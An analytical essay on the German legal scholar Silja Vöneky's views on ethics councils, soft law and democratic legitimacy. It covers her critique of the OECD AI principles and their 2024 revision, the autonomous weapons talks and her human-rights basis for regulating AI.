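# Silja Voeneky on law, ethics and non-binding AI principles

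## What ethics experts may decide in a democracy

Silja Vöneky (also written Voeneky) is a German legal scholar who teaches international law and the ethics of law at the University of Freiburg. She studies what happens when governments, research organisations or international bodies use ethics councils and ethical principles to steer a new technology, alongside binding law or in place of it. From 2005 she led an independent Max Planck research group in Heidelberg on the legitimation of ethical decisions in law, according to her official University of Freiburg CV (*Lebenslauf*). She sat on the German Ethics Council for four years, until 2016, and was a fellow of Freiburg's research group on responsible AI from 2018 to 2022. She came to AI late, after studying the same central question, who may settle an ethical matter for everybody else, in the cases of stem cells and dangerous viruses.

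### Law, morality and ethics

*Folgenreiche Forschung*, a 2015 article by Bessert-Nettelbeck in Freiburg's research magazine, explains the distinctions between law, morality and ethics in Vöneky's work using a case like that of a scientist who wants to alter the Ebola virus in the hope of finding a vaccine. The legal question is whether the experiment is an offence, and in a German high-security laboratory it is not. The moral question is roughly whether the scientist's friends and fellow citizens would approve of it or condemn it. Ethics examines the moral principles themselves and which of them should prevail when they conflict. For example, the work might endanger lives and still be justified if no other route leads to a vaccine.

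Hard law, such as statutes, EU regulations and treaties, is binding. Vöneky defines international soft law as non-binding rules that states or international organisations agree on although they could have made binding ones. This excludes a company's code of conduct or a campaign group's recommendation. In MaxPlanckResearch's *Turning Morality into Legitimate Law* (2007), she pointed out that nations accept declarations more easily than treaties, and pass them faster, because declarations bind them much less. She contrasted them with agreements on the Antarctic, which take extremely long to reach. She had helped to negotiate an annex on liability for environmental damage there.

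A rule or an authority is legitimate if there are good reasons to accept it beyond its legal validity. A rule's legitimacy can be procedural, based on who made it and how, or substantive, based on what it says. For Voeneky, substantive legitimacy depends above all on consistency with human rights.

### Why ethics bodies spread

France and Sweden set up national ethics councils in the early 1980s, and within 25 years nearly every democracy had one. The introduction to *Legitimation ethischer Entscheidungen im Recht* (Vöneky, Hagedorn and colleagues, 2009), a volume from the Heidelberg group, traces this growth. These councils advise lawmakers. Ethics committees, which developed alongside them, review particular research projects, mainly drug trials on humans. The term "ethics body" covers both. The European Union and UNESCO also set up councils, and UNESCO's visibly influenced the organisation's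 soft law on bioethics.

The editors offered several reasons without settling on one. Questions about embryos or the human genome seem to concern the future of the species. People also have strong intuitions about these questions and want the law to reflect those intuitions. And the field has no dominant theory, so the parties disagree about premises as well as results, which troubles anyone who has to write a rule. Ordinary technology assessment, which is based on natural science, therefore seems insufficient.

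In the same introduction, the editors warned of the "ethicisation of law", in which ethical standards replace or modify legal rules through guidelines and soft law, and so become indirectly binding. Their example was a code of conduct for nanotechnology research that the European Commission recommended in February 2008. Under the code, research should be ethically acceptable, and researchers should be accountable for its social, ecological and health consequences, even for future generations. Freedom of research is a fundamental right in the EU, but the code does not mention it. Those who apply the code are only asked, in the preamble, to observe the principles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights where appropriate. The non-binding code thus shifted the balance between a right and its limits without a legislature having weighed the two.

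Vöneky (2010) treats these problems over some 700 pages in *Recht, Moral und Ethik*, her habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies German academics for a chair. She asks how a democracy can make and enforce norms in areas that raise moral and ethical questions. According to the publisher's summary, she sets out what democratic legitimation the German constitution demands and the "narrow conditions" under which ethics committees are justified and required.

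### The argument, step by step

Voeneky made the core of her case in *Die Grenzen der Argumentationskraft*, a 2008 article in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. She developed it in an essay on ethical experts and moral authoritarianism for the 2009 volume, and returned to it a decade later in a chapter on scientific advice to politics. The three pieces agree on nearly everything and together set out a four-step argument.

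Voeneky's argument begins with the claim that people can justify ethical statements rationally. If they could not, an ethics council would have no subject to be expert in. The logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if we can check it through mathematics, logic or empirical science. Voeneky replies that this thesis fails its own test. The philosopher Alfred Ayer held that ethical statements express feelings. Voeneky objects that this view makes it hard to explain why people who argue about morals look for reasons at all, and why they distinguish justification from mere persuasion.

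Vöneky takes her positive standard from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Vöneky (2020), in *Wissenschaftliche Politikberatung*, lists his criteria of rational acceptability: freedom from contradiction, clear concepts, coherence, completeness, instrumental efficacy and functional simplicity. A theory deserves acceptance if it explains the matter well and no more plausible explanation is available. Ethics has no final proof and doesn't need one, because these criteria are enough to distinguish better positions from worse ones.

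This is the most philosophical step and the one a sceptic will resist first. Vöneky concedes in a footnote that the link between rational justification and truth is disputed. Christoph Möllers, a constitutional lawyer at Humboldt University in Berlin, drew a political point from this dispute when he addressed the Ethics Council in 2016 (transcript in Deutscher Ethikrat, *Ethikberatung und öffentliche Verantwortung*, 2016). He said that a respectable minority of philosophers still denies that anyone can justify moral statements, and that if the state is to be a home for all its citizens, it should perhaps be a home for their theories about morality too. Möllers did not think this made ethics councils unconstitutional, but a council that takes Vöneky's first step has already taken a side in the dispute.

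If ethical reasoning has standards, the experts are those who master them better than others. They know the theories and arguments and can test them. Voeneky limits their expertise to saying which answers to a moral question are reasonable. As she and her colleagues summarise the 2009 essay, ethical experts have no special knowledge or ability that would let them answer the question beyond that.

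The third step is that there are often several such answers. Ethics lacks the core of shared theory and the established ways of testing it that a natural science has. Its schools include utilitarians, who judge by consequences for welfare, deontologists, who judge by duties, and contract theorists, rights theorists and virtue ethicists. Further argument will not settle all of their disagreements. There are also dilemmas, in which every option is so terrible that even a rational person cannot see which is right. Voeneky takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man in occupied France must either nurse his sick mother or join the armed resistance. There are good reasons for each choice, and on her reading he is really deciding who he wants to be.

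Finally, Voeneky extends this argument to whole communities. In the Neue Zürcher Zeitung she gave two examples, shooting down a hijacked airliner headed for a skyscraper and importing embryonic stem cells. She argues that when reason allows several solutions, a state that picks one is deciding who it wants to be. Ethicists have no expertise in that, so the choice belongs to the community. In 2008 she left open whether a majority vote in the legislature was enough or whether other procedures, such as ethics councils, should supplement it. But by 2020 she held that in a parliamentary democracy the essential decisions belong to parliament, because the people elect it directly, its central debates are public, and voters can vote its members out.

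Voeneky's separate reason for denying experts moral authority is that respect for people as autonomous moral agents gives each of them the right to choose a moral standpoint. This would hold even if every moral question had one correct answer. Advisers can help people think more coherently and with better information, but their only authority comes from the arguments they offer.

The argument is weakest where it moves from Sartre's young man to the state. He lives with his own choice, at least in part, whereas a majority that defines "who we want to be" may be deciding for people who voted the other way or who will die as a result. Germany's parliament made such a choice about the airliner when it passed a statute allowing the air force to shoot. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the statute down in February 2006 because killing innocent passengers violated their human dignity. So reasonableness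 is not the only limit on what a community may decide about itself. Vöneky's wording allows for this, since she speaks of the leeway that *legitimate* solutions leave, but her argument about experts does not establish where that leeway ends, and she needs a theory of rights to do so.

### The mother and the child

Her 2020 example of a dilemma is a car accident in which either a mother or her child must die. Who should it be?

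An ethicist can help considerably by testing whether the reasons for saving one person over another are consistent and relevant. Someone who would spare the child because it has more years ahead must also be ready to prefer a woman of thirty to a woman of sixty, or explain why the cases differ. A preference based on skin colour fails any test of relevance. A few positions remain after this testing: save the child, save the mother, or refuse to rank the two and leave the outcome to circumstance. On Voeneky's account, no further expertise can settle the choice among them.

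The law generally doesn't prescribe a human driver's reflexes, but someone must write an automated car's rule beforehand, and that rule affects everyone on the road. The German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which reported in 2017 and rejected any ranking of victims by age, sex or physical condition. In 2021 parliament wrote a similar ban into the Road Traffic Act. Formally, this follows the division of labour Voeneky asks for, in which experts provide the reasoning and elected representatives make the decision.

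But the commission told parliament that one group of answers was unacceptable, rather than presenting all the answers as equally reasonable. If it was right, the choice between mother and child is partly a question of equal dignity, and less of it is open to a vote than the word "dilemma" suggests. If it was wrong, it presented a choice about identity as a finding, which Voeneky says experts should not do. Her scheme makes clear who decides among reasonable answers, but offers much less guidance on how to tell when an expert body has drawn the range too narrowly.

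### Two kinds of council

A minister set up the driving commission for one subject, with no statute of its own, whereas the German Ethics Council is permanent and based on an act of parliament. Germany, unlike the United States, has no general legislation on how ministries should compose such bodies, and the ministry that wants the advice usually picks the advisers. For the Ethics Council, the research ministry fills half of the seats and parliament determines the other half. Voeneky therefore considers the council to have indirect democratic legitimacy, unlike its predecessor, the National Ethics Council, which was not based on such an act.

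None of this gives the Ethics Council the power to decide, but it does affect how much initial trust the council's advice deserves. That is a matter of procedural legitimacy, which for advisory bodies Voeneky takes to mean a transparent process for choosing members that suits the task and balances the relevant disciplines.

Möllers is less impressed by the statute. It has the council's 26 members "represent" scientific, medical, theological and other interests, wording he found odd because a philosopher argues and does not represent philosophy. He attributed the problem to a clash between representation and the search for truth. The membership list reminded him of a German broadcasting council, with seats for the political parties to hand out. He suggested that a body whose only justification is that it differs from politics should owe its appointments less to politics. This is in tension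 with Vöneky's reasoning, because every additional tie to parliament makes a council more democratic but may also make its advice less independent. She wants councils to be both democratic and independent, and her detailed proposals, discussed below, are mostly attempts to achieve some of each.

### What the biosecurity opinion left to scientists

In 2012 two research groups, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, caused an international dispute with altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between mammals. The researchers thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics called for a ban on funding and publishing such work, and a moratorium followed. That summer the German government asked the Ethics Council to examine the rules on biosecurity, meaning protection against the deliberate misuse of research, in light of the freedom of research. Vöneky, who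 had led the working group, explained the result in *Ethikrat*, a 2014 interview.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids research on viruses for hostile purposes, and German genetic engineering law deals with laboratory safety. Neither covers peaceful research that somebody else might misuse. Science organisations, including the German Research Foundation in 2008 and the Max Planck Society in 2010, had filled this gap with their own codes.

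In its opinion of May 2014, the council recommended keeping the codes and adding a statute. A biosecurity code would make minimising risk a habit throughout the relevant research. The council also wanted a national commission with members from several disciplines to assess the most dangerous experiments by uniform standards. Parliament would define which research falls into this class and how the commission is composed.

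Bessert-Nettelbeck's article gives Vöneky's reasons for the split. Codes make scientists aware of the potential for misuse, and a research organisation can adopt one faster than a parliament can pass a law. They can also acquire legal weight in funding decisions or questions of liability. But they restrict the freedom of research, which the German constitution protects, and the Federal Constitutional Court requires the legislature itself to settle the essential questions that affect fundamental rights. Scientists alone therefore cannot decide when research must stop to protect public health. Another reason is that a dangerous virus in the wrong hands puts everyone at risk, not only researchers.

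The case shows that Vöneky accepts voluntary rules for some questions, depending on what is at stake and who bears the risk. Her approach still leaves much to experts. The proposed commission would weigh risks against benefits case by case, and whether a possible vaccine is worth a possible epidemic is hardly a technical question. Vöneky thinks a legal basis makes this weighing democratically legitimate, because parliament has defined the class of cases and the make-up of the commission. That is plausible if the statute also addresses the criteria. A law that only set up a commission and left the criteria to its judgement would move the decision from one group of scientists to another.

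### Objections

Some critics, including the philosopher Bert Heinrichs in the 2009 volume, doubt that ethicists should work closely with governments at all. Heinrichs reached this conclusion from two theories. Under Jürgen Habermas's theory, which grounds norms in dialogue among those concerned, applied ethics is not a science and ethicists deserve no privileged role in the dialogue. Under Kant's theory, applied ethics is a science, but closeness to power can disturb it. Stefan Zotti also drew on Habermas in the same book but reached a milder conclusion, that councils do legitimate work if they show politicians the options and encourage public debate.

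Voeneky agrees with Zotti about the task of ethics experts, and in 2020 she took seriously the worry that their advice could be distorted. She is more concerned about financial influence than about influence from ministers. Many members of AI advisory bodies represent companies or work for AI firms, and she expects this to create a structural bias towards overrating opportunities and underrating risks, even where everyone means well. Excluding all of these members is no solution, because hardly any AI experts are free of company ties. She proposes public support for independent researchers, disclosure of financial links, and a single long term of office, as for judges of the Constitutional Court, so that members don't adjust their opinions to secure reappointment. She also suggests an experiment in which several bodies consider the same question, to see whether members with company ties reach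 different results.

She also warns against a small circle of scholars sitting on many committees and so narrowing the debate. The warning applies to her own career, since she worked on the Max Planck Society's code before leading the Ethics Council's group on the same subject, and has since served on ethics bodies of the Max Planck Society and of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Her remedy is to disclose such overlaps, which makes them visible but does not reduce them.

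A different objection is that a democracy owes nobody a moral justification for its laws, and Möllers came close to making it in 2016. He said that moral arguments are permissible in a constitutional state but not necessary. German law imposes no general duty to give reasons for a statute, and the usual explanatory memorandum is part of the draft, not the enacted statute. He saw some wisdom in this, because calling opponents immoral pushes them out of the conversation, and a policy with too much moral justification leaves the next government no room to do otherwise. When council members pressed him, he clarified that he did not consider the state a moral vacuum, and that a moral principle gains privileged standing in it once politics or law has adopted that principle.

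Möllers and Voeneky largely agree on what an ethics council should do. Both think it should have no power to decide, and both prefer a clear account of the arguments to a single verdict. They disagree about the purpose of reasons. Möllers holds that democracy presumes everyone is equally capable of judgement, so argument is not a matter for experts. Voeneky accepts that irrational arguments may be heard in parliament, but she argues that advice helps to expose them. Once a council has published an opinion, which the press usually takes up, no minister can claim to be unaware of an argument. Her argument relies on the political consequences of bad reasoning, not on a legal duty to reason well, so it is compatible with Möllers's observation about statutes.

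Voeneky raises the objection that her own position could lead to rule by experts. Voters often follow a good story rather than a good argument, and a council of professors can look like a way to suppress their wishes. She agrees that advice must never end in an expertocracy that prevents debate. Advisers should set out several defensible solutions where several exist, admit the limits of what is known, and report serious opposing views even if they find them unconvincing. She hopes this will help stop politicians from calling each other's positions irrational when they are not.

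The reply deals with experts who make the decision, but it deals less well with experts who draw up the list of options, because a parliament choosing among three reasonable options has little occasion to ask about a fourth. Open premises and balanced membership help, and a national parliament at least has an opposition with an interest in finding the missing option. That check is weaker between states, where Voeneky's rule is that government representatives should choose among the solutions that experts propose. When she wrote, a fifty-member expert group had just done the groundwork for the OECD's recommendation on AI, which 42 states adopted in May 2019.

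## Where the OECD AI principles fall short

In May 2019 ministers from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, and five recommendations to governments. It is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adopt it to do their best to carry it out.

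In biotechnology, treaties prohibit hostile research and limit the risks of genetically modified organisms. In *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Vöneky (2020) found no general international rules of this kind for AI. She therefore closely examined the OECD principles, which 43 states had adopted by then, as a first attempt to supply such rules.

Voeneky grants soft law several advantages. Governments can draft it quickly and bring in experts alongside officials. It can record what states already agree on, and it may gain some normative force although it isn't binding. The OECD text fits her account fairly well. The responsible committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the resulting text in May 2019. A month later, the G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from it. By 2024,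 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the OECD principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The OECD's own review that year concluded that the text is a useful reference for national policymaking, but a self-assessment is weak evidence of influence.

### Who wrote the draft

Voeneky's first objection is to the principles' procedural legitimacy. She found it unclear which experts could take part, and she doubted the independence of those who did. The expert group included people from IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind.

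The OECD's list of participants partly answers Voeneky. It gives a delegation or group for each of its 55 names. National governments and the European Commission account for 33 of them, the OECD's business committee for four, trade unions and civil society for two each, and a technical association for one. The other 13 were "invited experts", including Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, delegations and advisory committees nominated the members. The group therefore had a regular nomination process, but the list gives no reasons for choosing the 13 invited experts.

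By this count, companies held only about nine of the 55 seats, but people who know a technology well can have more influence on a draft than their number suggests. USCIB, an American business association, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the Recommendation. A business association has reason to exaggerate its members' success, and USCIB's remark doesn't show which clauses they shaped. Governments held most of the seats, and an OECD committee then turned the group's paper into the draft Recommendation, so if the wording is soft, governments may have wanted it that way.

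Voeneky proposes a remedy that would make such influence easier to see. An international organisation or a state would consult three separate groups: independent experts without financial links to companies, experts who work for companies, and people from civil society and non-governmental organisations. Governments would compare the groups' recommendations, discuss the differences, and choose or combine the most convincing.

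Suppose the independent experts want companies to pay for the harm their systems cause, while the company experts want them to publish reports. In a mixed group, the two sides may settle on a word both can accept, like "accountable", and ministers may never learn that they disagreed. If each side wrote its own draft, the ministers would have to face the disagreement.

The drawback is that people in separate groups can't question each other's claims as they work. The independent group would also be the hardest to fill, since by Voeneky's own account hardly any AI experts are free of company ties. Her proposal still uses industry expertise, and it is hard to see how anyone could do without it. Much of the OECD text refers to "the state of the art", which the companies building the systems are often best placed to describe. Under her proposal, their contributions would be identified as coming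 from industry, but governments could still choose the least demanding draft.

Ienca and Vayena (2020) gave a sharper warning about companies in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe. They reviewed 116 AI guidelines and found soft law useful for influencing public decisions, but not a substitute for binding rules. They wrote that companies' self-regulation is at particular risk of being used to avoid binding rules, because of the conflict of interest. Their sample excluded intergovernmental texts, so the warning applies more directly to a company's own code than to a recommendation on which governments make the final decision.

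### Rights for companies to respect, policies for governments

Voeneky objects that the OECD principles shift attention from states to private actors, although human rights law places the duty to protect people on states. Under the human rights clause, AI actors should respect values and rights including freedom, dignity, privacy, equality and labour rights. The recommendations to governments cover investing in research, fostering a digital "ecosystem" for AI, creating a policy environment that helps bring trustworthy AI into use, preparing workers, and cooperating internationally, but they do not stress a government's responsibility to protect human rights where AI threatens them. Voeneky fears that this omission could start a trend that undermines state duties.

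The evidence does not fully support this fear. A non-binding text can't cancel a treaty obligation, and the preamble does refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to existing legal frameworks on human rights. Many other guidelines did worse. Nearly half of those that Ienca and Vayena reviewed did not explicitly recommend promoting human rights or warn against violating them. But Voeneky is right that when governments wrote recommendations for themselves, they left out a duty that international law already imposes on them.

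### "Should be accountable"

Voeneky reads the principle on accountability most closely. The principle is that "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles, in line with their roles, the context and the state of the art.

Voeneky traces the word "accountable" to Old French and Latin verbs for counting and reckoning. On her reading, being accountable essentially means reporting on what one has done. This duty is procedural and sets no standard for the outcome. The clause does not mention legal liability or legal responsibility. A company that explains what it did to make its system work properly has therefore been accountable, even if the system fails and injures someone. Because the text is non-binding and uses the verb "should", a company that doesn't report breaks no law.

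The clause on risk management has a similar weakness. Under the 2019 version, AI actors should apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of a system's life, addressing bias alongside risks to privacy, security and safety. Voeneky considers this an insufficient standard of due diligence because unjustified bias is one of AI's key problems. If a bank's lending software rejects women more often than men with the same finances, a legal ban on discrimination lets a rejected customer challenge the result. The OECD clause calls only for a process, adjusted to the bank's role and its "ability to act". A bank that identifies and records the bias, takes a few steps and keeps using the software could plausibly claim to have followed the clause. Another OECD principle calls for non-discrimination but gives the customer no claim against the bank.

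Etymology is the weaker part of Voeneky's argument, because a word's history does not fix its present meaning. Her own paper contains a counterexample in the 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, under which accountability "must be ensured in accordance with applicable international law", including through a responsible chain of human command. This ties the word to law under which states owe compensation and individuals can be war criminals.

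Voeneky's stronger argument is that the principles don't mention liability. An OECD recommendation could not by itself have made any company liable, but governments could have used it to recommend that national laws do so. Instead, they recommended reviewing those laws to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. Her complaint about the wording therefore ultimately rests on her complaint about the role of states.

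Voeneky ends her paper by calling for a "meaningful concept of accountability" that reduces risks in advance and gives operators incentives beyond pure liability. This approach makes sense for severe risks, where compensation may come too late to help.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. Some of the changes move closer to Voeneky's position. The OECD replaced the heading "human-centred values and fairness" with a longer one that puts the rule of law, human rights and democracy first and adds privacy. A new passage calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The list of risks to manage now includes human rights, labour rights and intellectual property.

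The OECD also expanded the passages on risk management and traceability and moved them into the principle on accountability. AI actors should be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions, so that they can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. This clarifies what an accountable company should do, but that is still limited to keeping records and answering inquiries. The OECD did not change the opening sentence that Vöneky criticised, and the principle still contains nothing about liability.

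The revision weakened the text in one respect. Under the 2019 version, people adversely affected by an AI system were to be able to challenge the outcome on the basis of "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Voeneky thought this clause had slightly more substance than the others. Under the revised version, AI actors should provide plain information of this kind only "where feasible and useful". A separate clause still provides for information that enables people to challenge an output, but that information no longer has to be plain.

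The revision does the least to address the role of states. The recommendations to governments cover the same five subjects as before, and none of them is about protecting people's rights from AI. Since 2022, the OECD has had a permanent working party on AI governance, which prepared the revision. It also takes advice from a network that mixes experts from government, business, academia and civil society. This arrangement is more durable than the 2018 group, but it is not the separation Voeneky proposed.

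### Is law too slow for AI?

Voeneky rejects the common defence of soft law that the technology moves too fast for anything firmer. Her main evidence is the regulation of automated cars. Germany's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to permit highly and fully automated driving functions, before the government's ethics commission had published its report. In 2017 and 2018 states also amended two UN regulations, on steering and braking, to create a legal basis for partly autonomous cars. The steering rules distinguish, for example, between a parking aid that works at up to 10 km/h and a system that changes lanes once the driver confirms. She concludes that states can agree on new norms very quickly if there is a strong interest in regulating, and that political will matters more than the pace of technology.

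The example shows that law can be made quickly, but the conditions were favourable. The vehicle rules allowed manufacturers to put something on the road, and states could build on an agreement from 1958. Rules that restrict a profitable or militarily useful technology face more resistance.

Germany passed its amendment on automated driving quickly, but the law was not especially good. It lets a driver use an automated function for its "intended purpose", which the manufacturer defines. Voeneky herself criticises this as too vague for a legal system that requires clear rules. Parliament was quick partly because it left an important question to the companies, and her objection to the OECD principles is similar.

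### Autonomous weapons

Voeneky illustrates the lack of political will with weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. Government experts had discussed them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. By 2019 they had agreed only on non-binding guiding principles. Austria wanted a treaty banning the weapons, Russia and the United States stressed their advantages, and Germany and France preferred a soft-law code of conduct.

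Even the meaning of human control was in dispute. Russia proposed that a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Voeneky pointed out that the upper-level system might be another AI, in which case no human would have to be involved.

Voeneky holds that the general rules of humanitarian law still apply to autonomous weapons. Under these rules, a state must pay compensation for violations by members of its armed forces. She argues that, by analogy, it is also responsible for everything its autonomous weapons do in their place, and that those who order the use of such weapons must answer for it too. But this leaves each state to interpret how the existing rules apply to these new weapons.

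By 2026 the positions had shifted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, 50 states, including Germany and France, called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. They planned 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument.

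The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the verb was chosen because Russia refused to accept "negotiate".

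This supports Voeneky's view that political will matters more than speed, but whose will counts depends on the voting rule. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single unwilling government can block negotiations even though more than 70 states wanted them.

### What principles need in order to be legitimate

If binding rules can fail in this way, soft law will remain important, and it matters what would make it legitimate. In *From Principles to Process*, Yilma (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, draws lessons from "internet bills of rights", the declarations of digital rights that multiplied after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. Most soon lost momentum. Yilma concludes that AI principles need a lasting institution behind them, an inclusive process, values from diverse cultures and a firm basis in established law. Without widely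 accepted principles, he warns, companies will be free to define notions such as fairness to suit themselves.

The OECD does well on the first of these conditions. It has a permanent working party and must review the text regularly. Yilma names the OECD and UNESCO among the bodies best placed to give AI principles some permanence.

The OECD principles do less well on inclusion. The expert group had no African delegation, and its only Latin American delegation was Mexico's. Vöneky calls the principles the first "universal" soft law on AI, which is too generous given the group's membership. Her proposed three groups would not correct the imbalance, because they separate experts by financial interests rather than by where they come from.

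Yilma wants AI principles to align with national and international legal standards, not merely refer to them. The OECD text names human rights, more prominently since 2024, but derives no specific duties from them. Yilma leaves open which legal standards should come first, while Voeneky gives priority to the human rights that already bind states.

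## Why she bases AI rules on binding human rights

Voeneky's rule that parliament chooses among the reasonable answers suits a democracy. At the international level, governments make the choice, and many of them are not accountable to a free electorate. They may agree on an AI rule quickly and with good advice, while the people affected by it have no say. The justification for such a rule must then depend more on its content.

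Voeneky and Neuman's *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, which came out of a 2016 symposium at Harvard Law School, leaves open whether legitimacy is possible without democracy. Voeneky's own chapter, *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), is about technologies that could kill most or all of humanity, possibly including engineered viruses and advanced AI. She points out that the debate on governing such risks had left human rights aside, and asks whether they could be its foundation. Her 2020 paper applies the chapter's argument to AI in general.

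### What makes an international rule legitimate

When Voeneky calls a rule legitimate, she means that it deserves acceptance, whether or not people accept it. Her claim concerns what would justify AI rules, whatever states now tolerate. It would be a poor description of world politics. In his chapter of the same book, Gerald Neuman finds that governments keep their full international standing if they observe a thin set of very basic human rights norms, and that there is no right to democratic governance.

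Voeneky holds that an international rule must be rationally acceptable and must cohere with existing international law, insofar as that law reflects justified moral values.

The word "insofar" matters because if someone must first separate the moral parts of international law from the rest, that task is ethics and the law adds little. In *Regeln für Ungeregeltes*, a lecture on the same research, Vöneky (2018) starts from the premise that human rights have their own ethical justification and that treaty rights correspond to it at first sight. This amounts to a presumption that treaty rights are morally justified, so anyone who thinks one isn't has to show it.

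Rational acceptability is harder to apply between states than within one. Hilary Putnam held that his criteria for it presuppose values, and that our idea of the good depends on assumptions about human nature, society and the universe, including religious ones. A liberal and a religious traditionalist can both argue coherently and still disagree about which reasons are relevant. Citizens of one country may share enough assumptions for the criteria to work, but UN negotiators can't count on that.

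No ethical theory is clearly better than the others, so Voeneky asks only which approach is most convincing for the problems that AI raises. She proposes human rights, which she counts as a deontological approach.

### The case for human rights

She calls her first reasons pragmatic. AI research and its effects cross borders, and human rights are universal moral values that also bind states. A right that is part of customary law binds all states, and one that comes from a universal treaty binds most of them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had more than 170 parties in 2020, including the United States. Courts and bodies such as the UN Human Rights Committee can apply these rights, an advantage that no ethical theory can offer.

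China, one of the leading AI powers, is a problem for this part of the argument because it signed the covenant in 1998 but had not ratified it when Voeneky wrote. For China, she therefore has to rely on other treaties and on customary law, whose content is harder to determine.

Voeneky concedes that the pragmatic case would convince few people if human rights were poorly suited to regulating AI. She thinks they are well suited because they already include the values in conflict. The covenant protects freedom of research as part of freedom of thought and expression, and life, health, privacy and protection from discrimination are legitimate reasons for limiting that freedom. A regulator who starts from human rights can therefore consider both sides of the dispute within one framework. Without it, a regulator can overlook one side, as the European Commission did when it left freedom of research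 out of its nanotechnology code.

Human rights also give individuals a claim to take part in decisions that affect them, so her approach restores some of the procedure that is missing between states, though perhaps not enough. Wilfried Hinsch argues in the Harvard volume that where people reasonably disagree about justice itself, an actual lawmaking process, rather than arguments about justice, has to settle which norms have authority. If he is right, a norm's good content can't fully make up for the lack of a vote. Voeneky herself writes that the procedural side needs more detail.

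### What is left for ethics

Other ethical principles still have a role, as long as they are compatible with human rights. For example, a hospital can use a principle of fairness to decide how to test diagnostic software on different groups of patients, which a ban on discrimination doesn't specify. But the hospital may not use that principle to justify a result that the ban forbids.

Sartor (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, arrives at a similar division of labour. Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist in Bologna and Florence, describes human rights as a bridge between ethics and law. "Privacy", for example, refers to a moral claim, an obligation of states under international law, and the detailed duties of companies under EU data protection law, all linked by a common interest.

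Sartor argues that ethics and law can't replace each other. Law is necessary where only coercion can stop an abuse, or where governments must spend public money. Ethics guides people within what the law permits and gives them arguments for changing the law. He suggests that online platforms may have an ethical duty to counter all hate speech, but that the legal duty should cover only extreme cases, because a broad legal duty with heavy penalties would endanger free speech.

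Sartor follows the economist Amartya Sen, for whom human rights are first of all ethical demands, some of which should never become law. Voeneky instead begins with the rights that already bind states and uses ethics to specify them. The two approaches lead to the same result in most cases. Where there is little binding law, Sartor's is more useful to a critic and Voeneky's to a judge.

### Why not simply weigh costs and benefits?

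In *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, Voeneky (2015) worried that institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Boston were studying how technology might destroy humanity mostly as a question of science or ethics, with hardly any legal arguments. She feared that utilitarian reasoning would become the main basis for new rules because it is easy to turn into cost-benefit calculations.

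In its simplest form, such a rule would allow any research whose benefits outweigh its risks. Voeneky objects that in many cases nobody has the figures needed to compare them, such as the probability that a modified virus will escape from a laboratory or that a criminal will misuse an AI system, or the value of basic research before it has produced anything.

This is a good objection to crude utilitarianism, but a more careful utilitarian can work with rough estimates. Voeneky needs estimates too, because she holds that the limits a state may put on research depend on how probable and severe the harm is. She says that risk-benefit assessment belongs in the interpretation of human rights, as far as it is possible and rational.

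Under her approach, a state that wants to restrict a researcher must meet the proportionality test by naming a legitimate aim and showing that the restriction is suitable, necessary and appropriate. The researcher doesn't have to prove first that the project will be useful. Human rights also limit what a large total benefit can justify. Suppose diagnostic software helps most patients but regularly misses a disease in one ethnic minority. The sum of benefits may still be positive, but anyone assessing the software under human rights has to consider the minority's claim separately. This seems a better reason than the missing figures for rejecting utilitarianism as the primary standard, although Voeneky spends more time on the figures.

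A rights-based approach is also hard to apply to risk. Voeneky credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with showing that a duty not to harm people can extend to a duty not to increase their risk of harm. Nozick also asked how small a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. Without a threshold, every car journey would violate someone's rights. Lawyers can use proportionality to argue about where the threshold should be, but it does not set the threshold.

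### Brain data from consumer devices

Voeneky's example of data that needs special protection is brain data, meaning quantitative information about the structure and function of a human brain. A headband sold for gaming or better concentration, for instance, might record brain signals, send weak currents through the skull, or do both, and the manufacturer could keep the recordings.

The recordings affect the buyer's right to privacy and, in the EU, the separate right to the protection of personal data. The currents may affect the buyer's health. Voeneky adds human dignity, and suspects that such devices have effects beyond those the drafters of EU product law had in mind. Freedom of research is on the other side, since the manufacturer may want to study the recordings.

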